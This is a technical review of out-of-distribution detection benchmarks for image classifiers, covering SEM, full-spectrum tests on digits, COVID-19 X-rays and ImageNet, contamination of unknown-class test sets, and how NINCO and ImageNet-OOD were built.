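SEM beats the Mahalanobis score by 17 to 19 points on near data in DIGITS and COVID, but only by about three in OBJECTS. On far data, it leads by at most four points and falls slightly behind in COVID, where it barely separates CIFAR-10 photographs from chest X-rays (52.50%). SEM does even worse on FPR95. On the far data in OBJECTS, it accepts 89.87% of the OOD images, more than any other method, compared with 76.98% for ODIN.

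Yang, Zhou and Liu explain that the older detectors rely on covariate shift, which is sometimes enough to catch far images. SEM is designed to ignore covariate shift, so it loses this advantage. Its results in the classic MNIST test also fit the suspicion that it subtracts too much. It scores 99.50% on letters but only 77.26% on textures, where the energy score reaches 99.93%.

The subtraction contributes little to the large gain on near data. In DIGITS, log p(x) alone reaches an AUROC of 87.28% on near data, and subtracting log p(x_n) raises this to 88.47%. The subtraction helps much more on far data, raising the AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%, although the first-layer statistics alone do better there, at 72.58%. Part of SEM's lead comes from extra training, which makes the style features of the training images more alike and pushes them away from those of artificially blended images. Without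 this training, SEM scores 83.03% on near data and 56.65% on far data. SEM's success on letters and clothes is therefore mainly evidence for modelling the top-layer features well, and only weak evidence for cancelling the style.

### Solving the classic test with the first layer

As a control, the researchers used p(x_n) alone as a detector in the classic MNIST test. It reached an AUROC of 99.79% on notMNIST and at least 99.9% on the other five OOD datasets. At the usual threshold, it accepted 0.78% of the notMNIST letters, while the energy score accepted 1.77%. First-layer means and standard deviations carry little information about which symbol an image shows, but they can reflect differences in line thickness or contrast between handwriting and printed fonts.

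A detector can therefore pass this test without recognising any digits, so a high score isn't evidence that a method detects new classes. Ahmed and Courville had reached a similar conclusion on CIFAR-10 with their model of pixel values. The control does not prove that the energy score also relies on style, because two detectors can reach the same result in different ways, but the drop to 25.49% is better evidence that it does.

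Yang, Zhou and Liu report the control only for MNIST, so it doesn't discredit every test without shifted images, such as the held-out-class tests that Ahmed and Courville's pixel model failed.

### Blurred leopards

CIFAR-100 is near-OOD in OBJECTS, but CIFAR-100-C is far-OOD. An image of a leopard is therefore near-OOD, and the same image with added blur is far-OOD, although the class hasn't changed. For ID images, however, a detector should treat a cat the same way with or without blur. Labeling CIFAR-100-C far-OOD makes sense only if "far" means a large change in appearance.

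Damaged CIFAR-100 images (CIFAR-100-C) are easier to detect than undamaged ones with some scores and harder with others. The AUROC rises from 63.85% on CIFAR-100 to 68.37% on CIFAR-100-C for the energy score, and from 74.70% to 78.89% for SEM, but falls from 72.05% to 68.13% for the Mahalanobis score. The benchmark mixes CIFAR-10-C with undamaged ID images. Comparing CIFAR-100-C with CIFAR-10-C alone would have been informative, because both contain damaged images and differ mainly in class.

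*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) calls such data covariate-shifted OOD, which is a clearer name. It studies streams of known and unknown objects where a shift, such as a change of weather, affects both at once. Under these conditions, some existing detectors that use information about the training distribution fall to an AUROC of about 50%.

### Are CT scans a new class?

The CT scans used as OOD images in the COVID benchmark have the same two labels as the X-ray classifier, although the full-spectrum paper says its OOD images come from "completely different classes". The scans come from *COVID-CT-Dataset* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2020), which contains 349 images of patients with COVID-19 and 463 images of people without it. If labels determine whether an image is ID or OOD, as they do for house numbers, the CT scans are covariate-shifted ID.

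Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, compare a chest CT slice with a low-contrast chest X-ray of a patient with the same disease. Both count as covariate shift under the usual definition, but an X-ray classifier may still read the poor X-ray correctly, while its answer for the CT slice would be meaningless. They propose a third category, contextual shift, for images of the wrong kind or the wrong part of the body, which a system should always reject.

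By this definition, every OOD dataset in the COVID benchmark is a contextual shift. The CT scans are the wrong kind of image, the bone X-rays show the wrong body part, and Hong and colleagues explicitly count non-medical images as contextual shifts. The benchmark has no example of the semantic shift that a doctor might worry about most, an unfamiliar disease in an ordinary chest X-ray. Such an example would be hard to add, because the "negative" label covers every chest X-ray without COVID-19, including those with other diseases.

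*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a later set of medical benchmarks with the same four groups, defines near-OOD differently. It counts images as near-OOD if the change is large enough that one should expect unreliable classification. One of its classifiers detects Alzheimer's disease in T1-weighted MRI scans, a common type. T2-weighted MRI scans count as covariate-shifted ID, but CT scans from the same study count as near-OOD, even though the diagnoses are the same, because the brain shrinkage that the classifier relies on is less visible in CT. This rule is sensible for a hospital, but it sorts images by the classifier's expected accuracy rather than by whether their diagnoses belong to the label set.

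In the COVID benchmark, the choice to count CT scans as ID or OOD changes which detector looks good. The energy score has an AUROC of 77.80% on bone X-rays but 13.14% on CT scans, and at the usual threshold it accepts 97.35% of the CT scans. If CT scans counted as ID, accepting them would be correct, and SEM's 99.51% would be a failure. SEM's result is also hard to reconcile with its rationale, since a score that ignores style should not separate two kinds of image with the same labels so well. The detectors may also be reacting to image quality rather than the scanning method, because Yang, He and colleagues cut the COVID-positive scans out of figures in preprints, with heights between 153 and 1,853 pixels.

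### When the hospital predicts the disease

The benchmark treats a change of hospital as covariate shift because it doesn't alter whether a patient has COVID-19. But a hospital's style can carry information about the diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks that correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of chest X-rays from two large systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays at one, Mount Sinai, and in 1.2% at the other, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 86.1% for pneumonia.

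Such a link breaks the independence assumption behind SEM. Suppose a detector is trained on data from both hospital systems, and the content x_s is whether the patient has pneumonia. With exact probabilities, SEM would be log 0.342 for a pneumonia patient at Mount Sinai and log 0.012 for one at the other centre, a difference of about 3.3. The second patient would seem much more unusual, even though the training data included both hospitals and both diagnoses.

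The way staff take an X-ray can also indicate how ill the patient is. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, point out that severely ill COVID patients usually have their X-rays taken lying down, from front to back, and healthier ones standing, from back to front. Hong and colleagues list the imaging view among the covariates. A severity classifier can use the view as evidence, but that evidence becomes unreliable when a hospital changes how it positions patients.

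*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that COVID classifiers use such cues, including the patient's position and the letters that mark left and right. Networks whose positive and negative training images came from different sources lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Training on X-rays from a single Spanish region, with positives from BIMCV, did not solve the problem.

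The risk for the COVID benchmark depends on where its negative X-rays come from. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* describes a version of BIMCV whose positives come from 11 hospitals in 2020 and whose negatives come from one hospital between 2009 and 2017, so a network could learn to recognise the hospital or the period instead of the disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used a version with positives and negatives from the same 11 hospitals and the same months. On that version, networks limited to differences in sharpness or contrast had AUROCs of 47% and 56% for COVID-19, close to guessing, compared with 84% and 81% on another public collection, COVIDx. The full-spectrum paper describes its negatives only as BIMCV images, so it could have used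 either version.

A more obvious flaw is that all 375 covariate-shifted X-rays are positive for COVID-19. A classifier that labelled every X-ray from another hospital as COVID-19 would be right each time. The test also can't show whether a detector wrongly flags healthy patients from those hospitals.

Gutbrod and colleagues question whether a medical detector should accept such images. They argue that hospitals often have too little data to train a model that works everywhere, so a warning about a new scanner may be more useful than requiring the model to handle it. They therefore test separately how well detectors flag covariate-shifted ID images. Their best method measures Mahalanobis distances in many layers, including the early ones whose information SEM subtracts. On their microscope images of tumours, it almost perfectly separates the training data from a group with a new species, cell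 type and scanner, but it does much worse when only the cell type is new.

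## ImageNet with corruptions, new styles and resampled photographs

The first full-spectrum benchmarks used small pictures or very few classes. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, extended the idea to ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training photographs. With so many known classes, almost any new object is related to at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled the ImageNet test sets near or far by how well detectors did on them, instead of by meaning. Researchers still use their selection of datasets in 2026.

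### The datasets

| Group | Dataset | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Training ID | ImageNet validation set | 45,000 ordinary photographs |
| Covariate-shifted ID | ImageNet-C | 10,000 digitally damaged photographs |
| Covariate-shifted ID | ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and toys, of 200 classes |
| Covariate-shifted ID | ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection |
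| Near-OOD | SSB-hard | 49,000 images of 980 other classes from ImageNet-21K |
| Near-OOD | NINCO | 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand |
| Far-OOD | iNaturalist | plants |
| Far-OOD | Textures | surfaces and patterns |
| Far-OOD | OpenImage-O | a varied selection from Open Images |

Only the full-spectrum test uses the three covariate-shifted sets. For tuning, Zhang and colleagues set aside the other 5,000 validation images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

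ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and artificial weather, each at five levels of severity. The 10,000 images are a random sample spread evenly over the 75 combinations, about 133 per combination.

ImageNet-200 is a smaller benchmark that uses only the 200 classes found in ImageNet-R. It keeps the same OOD datasets but includes only the ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 images from those classes. The smaller benchmark needs less computing power and lets researchers see how results change with the number of classes.

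### Does the label survive?

Zhang and colleagues treat all three changes as leaving the label unchanged, on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. They don't test this, and the example is easier than the real task because ImageNet labels dogs by breed, with more than a hundred classes that include the Siberian husky and the similar Alaskan malamute.

Images in ImageNet-C keep the labels of their undamaged originals. In this literature, a shift usually counts as covariate shift if a person would still give the image the same label. If heavy blur makes a husky and a malamute look the same, the husky image fails this test, because someone who sees only the blurred version can do no better than give each breed a 50% chance. Corruption at the highest severity probably has this effect on some images, mostly in classes that differ in fine detail.

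This can't affect the ImageNet-1K results much. About 2,000 of the 95,000 ID images are corrupted at the highest severity. Because AUROC averages over images, completely changing how a detector ranks these 2,000 could move the score by at most 2.1 points.

Label loss matters more in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, which applies corruptions at the highest severity to every image, known and unknown. It finds that a single direction in the network's features can still separate the two groups well, if one already knows which group each image belongs to. This doesn't show that the objects are still recognisable, since a detector can separate corrupted objects from corrupted textures without recognising them.

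Images in ImageNet-R are unlikely to lose their labels altogether, because a person had to recognise each rendition to label it. But a cartoon of a dog may not show a particular breed, and the medium can add a second label. "Comic book", "teddy" and "jigsaw puzzle" are all ImageNet classes, so a lion in a comic strip fits two classes. With 30,000 images, ImageNet-R also affects the results far more than the most heavily corrupted images in ImageNet-C do.

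ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, with no deliberate change. A perfect repeat would have produced no shift. The differences come from how the images were found and selected, which Zhang and colleagues call resampling bias. Of the three kinds of shift, this is the closest to covariate shift in the statistical sense, because ordinary photographs fall within the range the training data cover.

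Some of ImageNet's original labels are wrong. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. They identified 655 that show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". They could not settle on a label for another 980. OpenOOD uses nine tenths of the validation set as ID images, so the images that detectors are supposed to accept probably include about 590 of the 655.

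### Near means difficult

For CIFAR, OpenOOD sorts datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by what their images show. Zhang and colleagues find this "hard or ambiguous" for ImageNet, so they sort those datasets by detectors' scores instead. They then report that near-OOD data remain more challenging than far-OOD data.

That finding is partly circular, because a near group made up of the lowest-scoring datasets will have lower scores. Resemblance to known classes may still make detection hard, but this result can't support that idea, because resemblance played no part in the sorting. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, attribute the difficulty of SSB-hard to fine differences between its classes and the known ones. However, SSB-hard also comes from the same source as the ID images, so a detector has fewer differences in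 how the images were collected to rely on.

It is not circular to ask whether the order holds for detectors and networks that played no part in the sorting. It usually does, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues say that the groups differ in difficulty for all detectors, yet their own results for a score called RankFeat on ImageNet-200 reverse the order. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (RAS), which adjusts a network's internal activations before scoring, includes a more interesting reversal on a newer network, ConvNeXt-Base. The AUROC, averaged within each group, is:

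| Known classes, network and score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18, RankFeat | 56.9% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-Base, energy | 65.2% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-Base, energy after RAS | 76.3% | 90.6% |

RankFeat performs so badly that its order may mean little. But the energy score is a standard method, and on ConvNeXt-Base all three far datasets are harder to detect with it than both near ones. Adjusting the activations restores the usual order on the same network. If the field had first sorted datasets by their difficulty for the energy score on ConvNeXt-Base, plants and textures would have been in the near group.

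The boundary between the near and far groups is also somewhat arbitrary. With MSP on ResNet-50, the AUROC is 72.1% on SSB-hard, 80.0% on NINCO and 82.4% on Textures, so NINCO, a near dataset, is closer in difficulty to Textures, a far one, than to SSB-hard, the other near one. For Gram, a score based on correlations among features, the hardest of the five datasets on ImageNet-200 is iNaturalist, which is classed as far.

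Another drawback of sorting by difficulty is that mislabelled data look near-OOD. If a test set contains objects from known classes, a good detector accepts them and its score falls, so the dataset seems difficult. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) finds that many of the most confident mistakes on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests look like overlaps between known and unknown classes, or distinctions too fine for the label set. Even in Textures, a picture labelled "striped" may match the known class zebra.

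Zhang and colleagues also observe that detectors have improved more slowly on near data. ASH, a newer method, scores 2.2 points higher than MSP on near data and 10.5 points higher on far data. They suggest that researchers mostly designed their methods with far datasets in mind. The sorting could also contribute, because it groups together the datasets on which existing methods had made the least progress.

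The images from Rozumnyi and colleagues count as near because ImageNet's original annotators mistook them for known classes, a criterion that does not involve detectors. They are very hard to detect. The team tried 21 scores on each of eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Even with the best score for each network, FPR95 (the share of unknown images wrongly accepted) was between 64.4% and 80.2%. These results are better evidence that resemblance makes detection hard than OpenOOD's groups can provide.

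### From the standard test to the full spectrum

Adding covariate-shifted images to the ID set lowers the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than ten points. The table shows four of these methods on ImageNet-1K. GradNorm is computed from the gradients of the network's output, and MOS trains the network to sort classes into broader groups first. The full-spectrum result for ViM comes from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and the other figures in the first two columns come from Zhang and colleagues.

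| Method | Standard | Full-spectrum | Shifted images only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 47% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 53% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 52.50% | 35% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 60% |

The last column uses the same kind of calculation as for the digit benchmark. Ordinary photographs make up 45,000 of the 95,000 ID images, or 47.4%, so for MSP

0.6079 = 0.474 × 0.7602 + 0.526 × a

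and a is about 0.47. MSP therefore treats a damaged or redrawn known object as slightly more unusual than an ordinary photograph of a new one. ViM makes this mistake more often. MOS is the only one of the four that clearly ranks new classes as more unusual than changed known ones, although it was worse than MSP in the standard test.

The size of the drop depends on the mixture of images. On ImageNet-200, MSP's AUROC falls from 83.3% to about 54%, a drop of 29 points compared with 15 on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-R contributes all its 30,000 images to ImageNet-200, while the ordinary photographs number at most 10,000. Solving the equation with these proportions gives an AUROC of about 46% for the shifted images alone, almost the same as on ImageNet-1K. Most of the extra drop therefore comes from the larger share of renditions in the test rather than from lower robustness.

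Classification accuracy also falls, from 76.18% to 54.35%. If the second figure covers all 95,000 images equally, accuracy on the shifted images is only about 35%. Zhang and colleagues argue for accepting such images partly because flagging them discards correct answers. This accuracy weakens that argument, because with this classifier, flagging all the shifted images would discard about 17,000 correct answers and prevent about 33,000 wrong ones.

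### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images. Researchers developed several of the methods below to make classifiers more accurate under covariate shift. AugMix, for example, blends several altered versions of a picture, and StyleAugment repaints pictures in other styles. Zhang and colleagues combined them with various scores, including SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. The full-spectrum AUROC on ImageNet-1K is given as near / far:

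| Training | MSP | GradNorm | SHE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% / 72.3% | 62.7% / 83.5% | 61.2% / 83.0% | 54.4% |
| StyleAugment | 62.1% / 74.4% | 65.3% / 81.6% | 66.6% / 82.6% | 55.4% |
| AugMix | 63.1% / 74.6% | 67.1% / 81.3% | 69.7% / 83.1% | 57.5% |
| DeepAugment | 63.5% / 75.4% | 65.7% / 76.3% | 68.3% / 78.9% | 57.8% |
| PixMix | 62.5% / 73.5% | 61.1% / 70.0% | 65.0% / 77.0% | 57.3% |

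AugMix with SHE gave the best near-OOD result of the study, 8.45 points above ordinary training. On far-OOD data, augmentation helped MSP but usually hurt SHE and GradNorm, by as much as 13 points for PixMix with GradNorm. Zhang and colleagues do not establish why.

AugMix also helps in the standard test, where it raises MSP from 76.02% to 77.49% on near data and ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely less on features that happen to accompany a class. By the same calculation as before, MSP gains about 3 points on shifted images and 1.5 on ordinary ones. The larger gain on shifted images also fits a simpler explanation, since altered test images should differ less from the training data when that data includes altered images.

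### Full-spectrum scores in 2025 and 2026

The results above date from 2023. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* published a fuller comparison in 2026, again with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. It covers its own method, RAS, and some twenty older ones:

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.66% | 64.93% | 76.35% | 69.33% | 71.28% | 67.71% |
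| GradNorm | 61.33% | 64.06% | 87.62% | 85.99% | 76.85% | 75.17% |
| ViM | 45.88% | 59.12% | 72.22% | 93.09% | 75.01% | 69.06% |
| ASH | 54.66% | 66.38% | 89.23% | 89.53% | 81.47% | 76.25% |
| RAS | 51.45% | 63.17% | 82.69% | 78.09% | 75.85% | 70.25% |

ASH, a method from 2023, still has the best mean. Its lead over MSP comes almost entirely from the far datasets. On SSB-hard, where no method in the comparison exceeds 62%, ASH does worse than MSP and little better than guessing. The new method beats MSP on the far datasets but not on the near ones.

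Regmi (2025) reports in *AdaSCALE* that a successor to ASH, which adapts to each image, consistently outperforms rival methods in full-spectrum tests. Dai and colleagues use transformers and check whether the objects in a picture normally occur together, so a dog beside a shark would suggest that the image is out-of-distribution. Their mean full-spectrum AUROC is 3.51 points higher than that of a recent rival method with one transformer and 3.40 points higher with another. Ahmed and Courville, by contrast, wanted an object classifier to stay confident about objects in unusual settings, such as a bed in a kitchen.

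*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes its covariate-shifted images from ObjectNet, which contains images of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. A detector that looks for unusual combinations might perform worse on these images than on the noisy and blurred ones in ImageNet-C.

Some researchers instead treat these image collections as OOD data that a detector should flag. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts ImageNet-R as OOD. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests how well detectors flag ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. By this standard, the 80.5% AUROC that MSP reached on ImageNet-R in Wang and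 colleagues' test is fairly good. MSP does badly in OpenOOD's test because it is sensitive to the same shifts, and OpenOOD counts the shifted images as in-distribution.

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, say that detecting covariate shift is useful because a gradual change in a sensor or a hospital's data can be a warning that predictions are becoming unreliable. Another use is spotting AI-generated images. They divide covariate shifts into near and far, and say that the distinction mainly reflects difficulty. This gives the terms another meaning, in which a far image can show a familiar class.

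### When the label set is a list of words

Many recent detectors use CLIP and similar vision-language models, which have no fixed list of classes. The user supplies class names at test time, and the model compares each name with the picture.

Rozumnyi and colleagues describe the calculation. The model turns image x into a vector h(x) of length one, and each class name into a vector t_c, averaged over phrasings such as "a photo of a dog". The probability of class c is

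p(c | x) = exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(h(x)·t_k / τ)

where the sum covers the names on the list and τ is a constant, here 0.01. The simplest detector, MCM, takes the highest of these probabilities, just as MSP does for an ordinary classifier. NegLabel extends the sum to its negative texts, the words for things it should reject, and scores the picture by the share that falls on the known names.

Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.28 to "fox", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". The same model can then give three answers:

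- If the list is "dog, cat", MCM gives "dog" a probability of 95%, and the detector will probably accept the picture.
- If the list is "dog, cat, fox", "fox" gets 95%, and the picture is in-distribution.
- If "fox" is on NegLabel's list of words to reject, the known names get 5%, and the detector flags the picture.

An ordinary classifier's known classes are the ones in its training data, but CLIP's are the ones the user lists. A picture of a fox is therefore OOD for CLIP if the user's list leaves out foxes, even though CLIP has almost certainly seen captioned foxes in training. Covariate shift is equally hard to define for CLIP, because its training pictures from the web probably include many drawings and blurred photographs.

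Class names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If a user means only the bird but writes just "crane", you can't tell from the list whether a picture of the machine is in-distribution.

Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP, given only the class names, did much better than a standard transformer on far out-of-distribution data, in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. On near data, neither model was clearly better. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, gave more consistent gains with a simple classifier trained on its features.

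### Splitting ImageNet's own classes

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test includes corrupted images and renditions only for known classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ImageNet tests that treat known and unknown classes the same way.

The first, ImageNet-X, divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, and each half has 25,000 images. To keep the halves similar, Noda and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The classes fall under 558 immediate parents, and those under each parent were divided between the two halves. Dalmatians, for example, are known, and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. This resembles Ahmed and Courville's held-out classes on a larger scale, with a rule meant to make the unknown classes close relatives of the known ones.

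The rule cannot give every class a sibling in the other half, because with 1,000 classes and 558 parents, at least 116 parents must have only one class. But it defines nearness without using detectors' scores, so experiments can test whether ImageNet-X is difficult.

The second test, ImageNet-FS-X, adds images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C and uses the same class lists to split them into ID and OOD, so a painting of a dalmatian is covariate-shifted ID and a painting of a Great Pyrenees is OOD. About half the images in each group are covariate-shifted.

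Suppose a detector reacts only to style, giving every damaged or redrawn image a score of 1 and every ordinary photograph a score of 0. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, 40,000 of the 95,000 ID images get a 1, while the near-OOD images are essentially ordinary photographs and get a 0, so the detector's AUROC is about 29%. In ImageNet-FS-X it is about 50%, the same as guessing. Because sensitivity to style alone doesn't push the AUROC below chance in ImageNet-FS-X, a low score there is easier to interpret as a failure to recognise new classes.

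Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP. EOE asks a language model to suggest unknown classes, and CLIPN uses a version of CLIP trained to understand negated descriptions. CoOp learns better prompts from 16 images per known class, and NegPrompt also learns prompts for what the classes are not. The AUROC of six of the nine was:

| Method | OpenOOD's far datasets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
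|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% | 63.72% | 74.32% | 68.83% |
| NegLabel | 94.83% | 70.44% | 72.15% | 68.50% |
| EOE | 93.11% | 67.85% | 77.07% | 71.76% |
| CLIPN | 93.76% | 82.51% | 77.08% | 69.81% |
| CoOp | 92.38% | 67.54% | 76.63% | 69.41% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 76.91% | 80.95% | 75.14% |

NegLabel is the best of the nine methods on far data but does worse than plain MCM on ImageNet-X, probably because it chooses the words least similar to the known class names. A list built for dalmatians, for example, is unlikely to include Great Pyrenees.

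Every method does worse on ImageNet-X than on the far datasets, as expected for closely related classes. But eight of the nine methods do better on ImageNet-X than on SSB-hard and NINCO, which OpenOOD selected for their difficulty. ImageNet-X may be easier because it has 500 known classes instead of 1,000, and SSB-hard may contain objects from known classes.

Adding the shifted images lowers every method's score, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. Noda and colleagues conclude that methods trained on a few ImageNet images lose more than those without such training, because they come to depend on the look of ordinary photographs. But the average drops are close, 5.9 points with that training and 5.3 without, and the largest drop is CLIPN's, which uses no ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods hardly changes (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the full-spectrum version adds little to ImageNet-X for choosing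 among these nine.

A third benchmark applies the same design to wildlife camera and satellite images, where the covariate shift comes from new camera locations and later years. On the satellite images, which show types of buildings and land use, all nine methods score between 51% and 57%. On the wildlife images, NegLabel reaches 78.74%, although CLIP with class names alone identifies fewer than 15% of the known animals. The unknown group includes images with no animal in them, so part of NegLabel's score may come from detecting empty images.

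## Cleaning the list of unknown classes: NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

The ImageNet results in the previous section depend on the assumption that images labelled as unknown show none of the 1,000 known classes. In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that more than half the images in some popular test sets contain an object from a known class. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. Two newer test sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, are attempts to exclude these images. ImageNet-OOD is also designed to keep the unknown images as similar as possible to ImageNet's in everything but class.

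### Known objects in the unknown sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that known objects appear in 59.5% of the images in Places, 57.0% of those in Species (a collection of photographs sorted by species) and 41.6% of those in SSB-hard (one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet). The Places figure is for a subset of 10,000 photographs from 50 kinds of scene, which researchers had selected for use with ImageNet.

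The contamination can be categorical or incidental. It is categorical when the supposedly new class overlaps with a known one. For example, ImageNet has a class for agarics, a group of mushrooms, and *ImageNet-OOD* points out that Species includes one kind of agaric. Contamination is incidental when the class is new but the picture also shows something known, such as a forest path with a mountain bike leaning against a tree. ImageNet classifiers give each picture one label, and "mountain bike" would be correct for this one.

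*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) describes the same Places photographs as filtered to remove overlap with the known classes. A filter that works on scene names can't remove objects that happen to be in the pictures, which may explain why the two descriptions differ so much. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) give the overlap as almost 60%, but they are repeating the 2023 estimate, not confirming it independently. They leave Places out of their own tests. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* still used Places in 2026.

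Contamination of this size can give even a perfect detector poor scores. Suppose a detector flags every truly unknown image in Places and treats the known objects there exactly like ordinary ImageNet photographs. At the usual threshold, it accepts 95% of the known objects, which make up 59.5% of the test images. Its FPR95 is therefore 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, and its AUROC is 0.405 × 1 + 0.595 × 0.5, or about 70%.

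Contamination can also reverse the order of two detectors. Suppose detector A accepts 20% of the truly unknown images and 95% of the known objects, while detector B often rejects scenes whether or not they contain a known object, and accepts 40% of both groups. On the contaminated test, A's FPR95 is 0.405 × 20% + 0.595 × 95%, or about 65%, and B's is 40%. On the cleaned test, A's falls to 20% and B's stays at 40%. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared real detectors before and after removing the known objects, and found that both the error rates and the ranking changed.

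The estimate for SSB-hard affects OpenOOD's claim that this set is near. MSP's AUROC on it is 72.1% with a standard network, compared with 80.0% on NINCO. If the contaminated 41.6% of SSB-hard scored just like ordinary known images, then

0.721 = 0.584 × a + 0.416 × 0.5

and a, the AUROC on the truly unknown images, would be about 88%. SSB-hard would then be easier than NINCO. This is probably too generous, because a known object at the edge of a picture is likely to look less familiar than one in an ordinary ImageNet photograph. If the contaminated images had an AUROC of 65% against ordinary ones, a would be 77%. Either way, some of the difficulty that made SSB-hard "near" comes from objects that a detector is right to accept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* still uses both SSB-hard and NINCO as tests of semantic shift.

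### How NINCO was made

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues first chose classes that do not overlap with any of ImageNet's, which deals with categorical contamination. They then checked every image and kept only those without an object from an ImageNet class anywhere in them, which deals with incidental contamination. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

NINCO is small because checking every image by hand is slow. It has about an eighth as many images as SSB-hard and only 64 classes, compared with the 1,000 known ones. The ImageNet-OOD paper also objects that NINCO's images come from outside the ImageNet family, so they may differ from the known images in how people found and selected them. A detector could then score well by recognising an image's source instead of its unfamiliar class, as Ahmed and Courville had found with CIFAR-10.

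### Choosing 637 classes for ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 known classes were drawn. The known and unknown images were found and labelled by the same procedure, which should keep covariate shift small. Both sets also take their class names from WordNet, and most of the work went into deciding which of those names fall outside the known classes.

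The first step removes the known classes and all their ancestors and descendants in the hierarchy. For example, "frozen dessert" is an ancestor of the known class "ice cream", and many pictures of frozen desserts show ice cream. Images of a descendant also show the known class. ImageNet-O, an older test set, contains "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class.

This step relies on WordNet having the right links, which it often lacks for living things because it sorts them partly by biology and partly by everyday categories such as "herbivore". For example, WordNet does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", so the first step would keep "herbivore" as a new class and fill it with pictures of a known class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore removed everything under "organism". The removal seems incomplete, because the published list still contains nurses, astronauts and several other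 kinds of people.

After these two steps, 5,074 candidate classes remained. Comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so the researchers looked only at sister classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The sisters of "microwave", for example, include "food processor", "ice maker" and "coffee maker". This reduced the candidates to 2,874 and the comparisons to 13,831. They assumed that classes in distant parts of the hierarchy don't look alike, because ImageNet's makers had considered ambiguity when they chose the known classes.

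Looking at pictures was still necessary because some classes that are far apart in meaning or clearly distinct in the hierarchy can't be told apart in a photograph. Violins and violas look almost the same unless they are side by side, where the viola is visibly larger. "Violin" is a known class, and annotators have probably labeled some violins as violas. Pictures of aqualungs may all be labeled correctly, but an aqualung is a diver's breathing apparatus, so nearly every picture of one also shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. An earlier benchmark had a similar problem with "basin", whose pictures of water are often interchangeable with those of the known class "lakeside".

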